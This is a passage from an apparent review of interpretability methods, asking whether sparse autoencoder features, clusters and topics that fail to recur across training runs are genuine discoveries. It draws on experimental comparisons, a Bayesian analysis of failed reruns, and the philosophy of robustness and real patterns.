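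Brzozowski and Chung's second objection is that if all the activations share a large offset from zero, their k-means centres share it too, which raises the cosine between them. For example, the centres (1, 0, 0.75) and (0, 1, 0.75), where the last coordinate is the offset, have a cosine of 0.36, which falls to 0 when the offset is subtracted. On real activations, the average cosine between two centres was 0.362 for Pythia and 0.298 for DINOv2, and centring the data reduced both to almost exactly zero.

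Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library, but this does not prove that the paper's figures came from uncentred data. The offset is unlikely to explain most of the 0.927 anyway. Fel and colleagues report a stable rank of 5.89 for that dictionary, which under the usual definition means that the average cosine between two of its directions was at most 1/5.89, or 0.17. The shared start is the more serious problem, and Brzozowski and Chung centred the data when they tested it. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

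The hull may still have other benefits. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether some feature indicated the presence of each object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and a TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of possible objects. This test does not compare runs, so a shared start cannot create false agreement. But the comparison did not include a TopK SAE that started from k-means centres, so the better start could again explain the higher accuracy.

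A shared start can also mislead researchers who compare published SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this happened with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all began from the same seed. Researchers can check for this by counting the matched features that have the same position in both dictionaries. If the positions were unrelated, one-to-one matching would produce about one such pair on average, however large the dictionaries, so hundreds of pairs would suggest a shared start.

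### Restricting the solutions

Other methods change what the SAE can learn, and researchers test them by comparing runs that start from different seeds. Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in stages to bring it closer to the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. They first allowed negative activations, so that a single feature can represent a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that pushes features likely to be active together towards right angles to each other. Overlap again means the Jaccard index of the matched active features.

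| Model | SAE | Average cosine | Overlap | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative activations allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Pythia-160M | Right-angle penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.217 |
| DINOv2 | Negative activations allowed | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.235 |
| DINOv2 | Right-angle penalty added | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.237 |

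Most of the improvement on Pythia came from the negative activations, and the penalty reversed part of that improvement. On DINOv2, the penalty improved the overlap but not the directions. Both versions had a reconstruction error 7% to 9% higher than the TopK SAE's. The five-step encoder had an error 11% or 12% lower than the TopK SAE's, but its runs agreed less than ordinary TopK runs did.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, restrict the relation between the encoder and the decoder. They noticed that the product of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors is usually either close to 1 or close to 0, and that features with a low product tend to be missing from a larger SAE trained for comparison. Their method makes the product exactly 1 for every feature. If $d$ is the decoder vector and $a$ is a vector that training can change freely, the encoder vector is

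$$w=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

For $d=(1,0)$ and $a=(0.4,0.3)$, this gives $w=(1,0.3)$, whose product with $d$ is 1.

The method improved reconstruction and almost eliminated features that are never active, which made up about 20% of the 4,096 features in ordinary ReLU SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, runs with different seeds also agreed better throughout training, but the paper shows this only as curves, without numerical values. Part of this gain may come from having fewer inactive features, since they lower the average agreement. The constraint cannot force two dictionaries to agree, because it allows any set of decoder directions and adjusts only the encoder.

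Weight regularisation, a penalty on large weights, left about 90% of the SAE features on Pythia-70M inactive, while the rest agreed better across runs. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they left that comparison to future work.

They also found that adding a feature's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures leave out features for which a language model could not write a valid description. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had a valid description, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with the penalty did. Counting the other 115 as failures would reduce the 13.0% to 8.0%, so most of the apparent gain depends on leaving them out.

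### Solving for the activations

Because the encoder's errors can also affect the dictionary, Choi and colleagues remove the encoder altogether. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning, repeats three steps:

1. For each input $x$, search for the non-negative activations $z$ that minimise $\tfrac12\lVert x-Dz-b\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $D$ is the current dictionary and $b$ is a bias.
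2. Keep the features that this search selected, but recompute their strengths without the penalty, which makes them too small.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the dictionary, with an extra penalty on similar features that are active on the same input.

They compared it with six types of SAE on two image models and two language models, using three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and three seeds. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched activations was 0.78. These scores are 18% and 36% higher than the averages of the other six methods, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best competing score on each measure, so the clearest gain is in the activations. Reconstruction was about as good as with the other methods. The main drawback is slower training, because every input needs its own search.

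A worse dictionary can get a higher stability score. When Choi and colleagues left out the third step, the penalty on similar features, the average cosine on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-duplicates of others, compared with one when they included the penalty. If every run learns many copies of a few easily found directions, the copies match each other and raise the average. A fair comparison of methods therefore also has to count inactive and duplicate features.

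No study has compared all these methods under the same conditions. Choi and colleagues' comparison did not include archetypal SAEs, aligned training or weight regularisation, and the stability scores in the other papers come from different layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training.

### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 features most likely to recur as the starting directions of a new SAE. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary made from the features least likely to recur did much worse, and one made from a random selection fell in between. Choosing a prototype run for a topic model is similar, but it keeps one whole run instead of combining parts of several. Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a simpler ensemble by Gadgil and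 colleagues (2025), which joins the features of all the runs without removing duplicates.

The earlier SAEs had different starting weights, so their agreement did not come from a shared start. But two new SAEs built from the same pool would start from the same weights and would agree for that reason alone. To test the whole procedure, researchers would have to build each SAE from a separate set of runs.

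The same caution applies to two methods that Jedryszek and Crook describe. Marks and colleagues (2024) train several SAEs side by side with an objective that rewards them for learning similar features. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) train SAEs one after another and carry the encoder directions of the most influential features into the next round, where they stay fixed. From a dictionary of about 65,000 features, 197 persisted across the rounds, partly because the method carries features forward.

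### A better estimator or a forced answer

Even runs that converge from different starts may agree only because the method forces them to. A strong penalty in the loss for moving away from a fixed reference dictionary would make every run end near that dictionary, whatever the data. The evenly filled line was a milder case, since k-means always moved the boundary to the middle even though the data had no clusters.

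A constraint can also make runs agree on a wrong solution. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are always active with strengths between 1 and 2. The data then fill a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). An SAE with two features, no bias and non-negative activations can reconstruct the square from the true directions or from many other pairs whose non-negative combinations cover it, so ordinary runs may disagree. If the directions must lie in the convex hull of the data, the only pair that reconstructs every point is (2, 1) and (1, 2). Every successful run will find this pair, even though each direction is about 27 degrees from the nearest true feature.

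When runs agree under a constraint, the data and the constraint together favour one answer. Their agreement supports a claim about the data only if the assumption behind the constraint holds. For example, sparsity helped factor analysis find the true factors because most factors really were zero for most people.

Three tests together could distinguish a better method from one that forces an answer:

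1. Start every run independently, including any k-means centres or pooled features, and check whether the runs converge.
2. Repeat this on random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If the runs agree equally well there, their agreement does not depend on sparse features in the data.
3. Repeat it on artificial data with known features, some of which violate the method's assumptions. A better method should find the true features more often, while a method that forces an answer will make the runs agree on the wrong ones.

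The third test is the most informative because it measures recovery as well as agreement. Choi and colleagues carried out part of it with 16 kinds of artificial data. Their method recovered the true directions and activations almost perfectly. Across all the methods they tested, agreement between runs correlated with recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But the true features in these data had random directions and occurred independently, which suits sparse coding. The results do not show whether runs would also agree on the right features if one feature never occurred without another, as "dog" never occurs without "animal".

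## Whether a component that fails to recur counts as a discovered concept

Researchers who call a component a discovery may be making any of three claims:

- The pattern is present, meaning that something in the data or the network's activations varies as the component describes.
- The component is a natural unit and not just one of several equally good ways to divide a region.
- The network uses the component, so changing it changes what the network does.

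Some of these claims can be true of a component while others are false. For example, the days of the week form a ring in Llama, and an SAE feature might cover the stretch between Tuesday and Wednesday. That feature responds to a pattern that is present, and removing the feature would probably change the model's predictions. But it isn't a natural unit, because another run could divide the ring differently.

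Researchers can check directly whether a pattern is present, so a failure to recur is least informative on that question. The feature for Supreme Court citations had no close counterpart in a second run, but its description predicted well when it was active. The activations therefore contain information that separates those citations from other text. This is a modest claim, since features in random networks can pass the same test.

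A component's failure to recur counts more heavily against the claim that it is a natural unit. If the data favoured one way of dividing a region, separate runs should agree on it, but only if the method could find it. When Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane, SAEs did not recover them consistently, even though the features were real units by construction.

Non-recurring features can also have large effects on a network. Delisle and Tan found that few of the most influential features of a TopK SAE for GPT-2 had counterparts in other runs. Clusters and topics usually describe data rather than a network, so only the first two claims apply to them.

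### How much a failed rerun should lower confidence

The answer depends on how often real components recur. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any rerun, that a component is real in whichever of the three senses is at issue. Let $r$ be the probability that a real component recurs in a further run, and $a$ the probability that an artefact does. If the component fails to recur in $m$ independent runs, the probability that it is real becomes

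$$P(\text{real}\mid m\text{ failures})=\frac{\pi(1-r)^m}{\pi(1-r)^m+(1-\pi)(1-a)^m}$$

This illustration assumes that a component is initially equally likely to be real or an artefact ($\pi=0.5$) and that artefacts recur 10% of the time. If real components recur 80% of the time, a component that fails to recur once has a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, of being real. If real components recur only 25% of the time, that probability is 0.375/(0.375 + 0.45), or 45%.

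| How often real components recur | After one failed rerun | After eight failed reruns | After one successful rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | Below 0.001% | 89% |
| 25% | 45% | 19% | 71% |
| Half of them 80%, the other half 25% | 35% | 10% | 84% |

A run might find a real feature only 25% of the time, which is roughly the rate for the features in the artificial plane. Eight further runs would then all miss that feature about 10% of the time ($0.75^8\approx0.10$), so some of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine runs could be real.

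The rate at which artefacts recur, $a$, matters just as much. If artefacts recur as often as real components, no number of reruns changes the odds that a component is real, and shared starting weights can nearly produce this situation. Researchers can roughly estimate $a$ from a null baseline, such as SAEs trained on a network with random weights. The rate for real components, $r$, is harder to estimate because researchers must know which components are real, which usually requires artificial data.

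### Recurrence as a minimum requirement

Song and colleagues call consistency between runs an "achievable and necessary standard" for research on the inner workings of networks. Their argument is partly practical, since researchers steer models, remove unwanted knowledge and trace computations by acting on particular features. If those features exist in only one run, the results may depend on the seed. The problem grows when one group publishes an SAE with descriptions of its features and many others build on it.

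Nelson and colleagues consider identifiability a "bare minimum" because people use SAEs for high-stakes purposes such as overseeing models. They also argue that if two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the true features, so agreement between runs is necessary for finding them. Researchers can also measure agreement on a real network, where they cannot measure recovery of the true features.

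For single directions, a bound on the angles makes the argument exact. If two runs each have a feature within 22 degrees of the same true direction, those features are at most 44 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least about 0.72, enough to match at the usual threshold. If a feature in one run lies that close to a true direction but has no match in the other run, the other run must have missed that direction.

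This also shows why recurrence is a weak test of individual features. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. Discarding every feature found in only one run would remove correct features that the other run missed.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that a strict standard could lead researchers to overlook features for minority groups, rare behaviours or languages with little text, because these may recur less often. They also accept that inconsistent features can be useful in exploratory work, and that consistent ones can still give plausible but false explanations. They say that for a single applied study, longer training or a wider search for good settings may be a better use of computation than a second run.

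Requiring recurrence is more convincing as a test of methods than of individual features. Song and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate a method's average consistency. Judging a particular feature takes more, because a feature with a 25% chance of recurring in any given run will not appear in either of two further runs 56% of the time.

### Useful divisions with no claim to uniqueness

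Because runs disagree, Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list of what the model uses. In the 2025 version of their paper, they describe the search for features as looking for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which can themselves be divided further.

Leask and colleagues reach a similar position. They ask whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic. Their experiments suggest that the units SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic, and the researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. On this view, the right SAE width depends on the task.

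The best argument for counting a component that fails to recur as a discovered concept is that many tasks don't need a unique answer. Someone who wants to find Supreme Court citations in a large archive can test a citation feature on labelled examples. If it works, its absence from another run is irrelevant, and requiring it to recur would exclude a useful tool.

The view is inadequate when researchers want to conclude that something is absent. Suppose an auditor searches one SAE for a feature related to lying and finds none. If each run has a 25% chance of containing that feature, the search would fail 75% of the time even though the feature is real. The auditor would need 11 independent runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A useful but incomplete division therefore cannot show that a model will never lie.

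Comparisons can also change with how a run divides the text into topics. In the example of two newspapers, which one covered the economy more depended on whether a run put taxes in its "economy" topic. Either version of the topic could be useful, but readers of a report that said only "the economy" would not know that the ranking depended on this choice. Researchers who don't claim that their division is the only valid one need to state what the component includes and check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable divisions.

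### The shared region as the discovery

If runs divide the same region differently, the region may count as discovered even if the individual components do not. This is clearest in factor analysis. In the example of the language and mathematics tests, the covariances determine the plane that the two factors span but not the axes within it. An analyst can claim to have found the plane without claiming that "linguistic ability" is a more natural axis than "general ability".

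Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the features that failed to recur lay in much the same part of the space in every run. Bhalla and colleagues go further and propose replacing single directions with geometric objects, such as rings and curved surfaces, as the basic units of interpretation. They think this would also explain why steering a model with one feature often works poorly. If a feature covers one patch of a ring that represents the days of the week, strengthening it pushes the activation outwards, off the ring, instead of along it towards another day.

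Finding the same region in two runs is strong evidence only if the region is small. In 768 dimensions, a random plane accounts for an average of 0.26% of a direction's squared length, so two runs would be very unlikely to find the same plane by chance. A random region of 450 dimensions accounts for 59%. GPT-2's unstable features spread across at least about that many dimensions, so the region they share is far too large to count as one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also mention that transformers such as GPT-2 tend to concentrate their activations in fewer dimensions anyway, so the region might partly reflect the architecture.

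Reporting only the region can also leave out real features. In the artificial data, an analyst who reported only the plane would have been right but would have missed the 20 true features it contained. It is still unclear what the right object is for curved concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of "manifold", the mathematical term for a smooth curve or surface, as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

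### Letting interventions decide

Another possible position is that recurrence matters little and researchers should instead change a component and observe the effect. If the aim is to learn what a network uses, this is the most direct test. Chanin and colleagues showed by removing the "short" feature that it carried information about the word's first letter. That finding would stand even if no other run had a "short" feature.

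However, a component's effect does not show that it is a natural unit. In GPT-2, for example, the influential features that failed to recur jointly reconstruct a single dominant direction. The network depends on that direction, but how an SAE divides it among features can be due to chance in a particular run.

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1981) gives a reason to prefer the larger object in such cases. Suppose a cause is something we can change to change an outcome. If most changes to the fine details leave the outcome the same, a coarser variable that ignores those details is the better candidate for the cause. Replacing one run's features for the ring with another run's would leave the reconstruction, and hence the model's output, unchanged. Changing the position on the ring does change the output, so the position is a better causal variable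 than the activation of any one feature.

A small average effect can also mislead when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 0.18% of tokens, the average for GPT-2's unstable features. If removing it raised the loss by 1 on each of those tokens, the average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.0018. To test whether the network uses a rare feature, researchers need to measure the effect of removing it where it is active. They should also compare that effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, since almost any large enough change to the activations will alter the output.

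### Whether reruns are independent evidence

Recurrence seems persuasive because scientists generally trust results they can reach in several ways, which Wimsatt calls robust. People trust that a table is real, for example, partly because sight and touch locate its edges in the same place. To test robustness, researchers examine several independent ways of detecting or deriving something, identify what stays the same, determine how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails.

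The strength of this reasoning comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of $m$ independent methods has a probability $p_0$ of going wrong, the probability that all of them do is

$$p=p_0^m$$

If three methods each go wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three go wrong only 0.1% of the time. But suppose each run of an SAE goes wrong 20% of the time, and half of these failures come from a flaw in the objective that affects every run. Then the probability that all runs go wrong is at least 10%, however many runs there are.

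Wimsatt illustrates the problem with group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups survive or multiply. The biologist Michael Wade examined twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that group selection would rarely matter, but in his experiments with flour beetles it had a strong effect. The models had looked independent, but each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which worked against group selection.

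Reruns of an SAE usually have even more in common than those models did, because they share the data, the objective and the architecture. If their starting weights differ, agreement between them shows that a component does not depend on those weights. It does not rule out errors caused by what the runs share. For example, k-means can split an evenly filled rectangle into the same two halves on every run, even though it contains no separate clusters.

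*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) uses bathroom scales to explain when agreement is convincing. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, they are unlikely to share a fault, and the person's weight explains why they agree. Models that contain no measurements lack this causal link, so the truth of their shared conclusion would not by itself explain why they agree. SAEs are more like the scales, because the activations influence what they learn. But reruns with new seeds are like scales from a single factory, which may all have the same fault.

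Harris's title refers to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Levins meant that a result is more trustworthy if several models reach it despite making different false assumptions. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this follows only in special cases. A result must be true if all the models imply it and at least one of them is true, but their agreement proves nothing if all the models are false or nobody knows whether any is true. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes Orzack and Sober's verdict that robustness "lacks proper definition". According to a handbook chapter by Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, critics have mainly attacked Wimsatt's condition that the methods be independent.

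Both objections apply to reruns. Every SAE is built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. If a concept actually forms a ring, that assumption is false for it in every run, and a hundred runs could produce the same seven features without showing that the model has seven separate concepts. Orzack and Sober's argument is less damaging to the weaker claim that agreement makes a component more likely to be real. By the calculation with $r$ and $a$, a match is evidence whenever real components recur more often than artefacts.

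One proposed alternative to strict independence is to ask whether a new test could rule out a rival explanation for the agreement so far. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this approach for models, but it is a practical way to decide what to change in the next run:

| Rival explanation for the agreement | Change that would test it |
|---|---|
| The runs had the same starting weights | Start each run independently |
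| The component reflects an accident of the sample | Train on different text |
| The objective or the encoder favours the component | Use another type of SAE, or a method without an encoder |
| The component appears only at one dictionary size | Vary the width |
| The component is an accident of the network's own training | Retrain the network and compare activations |

When two methods differ more, their agreement is stronger evidence, but a failure to agree is weaker evidence because it has more possible explanations. If a feature is missing from a rerun that changed only the seed, the method did not find it reliably, but if it is missing from a much narrower SAE, that SAE may have had too few latents to represent it.

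Wimsatt also gives an example of a real object that disappeared from images because it did not recur in the same place. Scientists combined many pictures of Mars so that random noise would average out. The planet's moon Deimos was in a different place in each one, so the procedure removed it too. The scientists knew that Deimos existed and could adjust the procedure to find it.

A rule that matches single directions could likewise remove real structure that takes a different form in each run. Comparing the regions that features span, or what they do together, might recover it. But unlike the astronomers, researchers who study networks usually don't know in advance what they are missing, and a loose enough matching rule will also produce matches in noise.

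### Rival patterns in the same data

The discussion of robustness assumes that when two results conflict, at least one is mistaken. The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned this assumption in *Real Patterns* (1991). For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every detail. The description can contain errors, as long as the description and its corrections are together shorter than the full list.

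For illustration, suppose an image has 900 dots, each black or white, so listing them all takes 900 bits. One observer describes simple stripes, which take 30 bits to state but get 15% of the dots wrong. Identifying the wrong dots takes about 549 more bits, for a total of 579. Another observer describes a more complicated pattern, which takes 150 bits and gets 10% wrong. Correcting those dots takes about 422 bits, for a total of 572. Both descriptions are much shorter than the full list, although they differ on many of the dots.

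Dennett argues that two such patterns can be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. An observer should choose between them based on the purpose and on how many errors are acceptable. On this view, a component that fails to recur can still describe a real pattern, because the second run may have found a different description that works just as well. For example, the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 can be divided into three clusters in two equally good ways.

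This supports the view that components are useful divisions, but it does not make every component real. A dictionary can compress the data well even if many of its features contribute little, and even random directions can reconstruct a large part of some datasets. A component should therefore count only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to describe the component itself. Researchers should check this on new data, because a component that fits only the noise in the training sample will not help there.

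Reruns with the same objective and architecture also have the same standard for a good description. In a TopK SAE, for instance, the width and the limit on active features determine how much detail a description may contain. Agreement between runs may therefore show only which pattern is best under those limits. At one width, narrower features largely replaced a broad feature for the prefix "a", but the broad feature returned at a much larger width. Under Dennett's account, both descriptions can be real, but that is no reason to call either one the natural unit.
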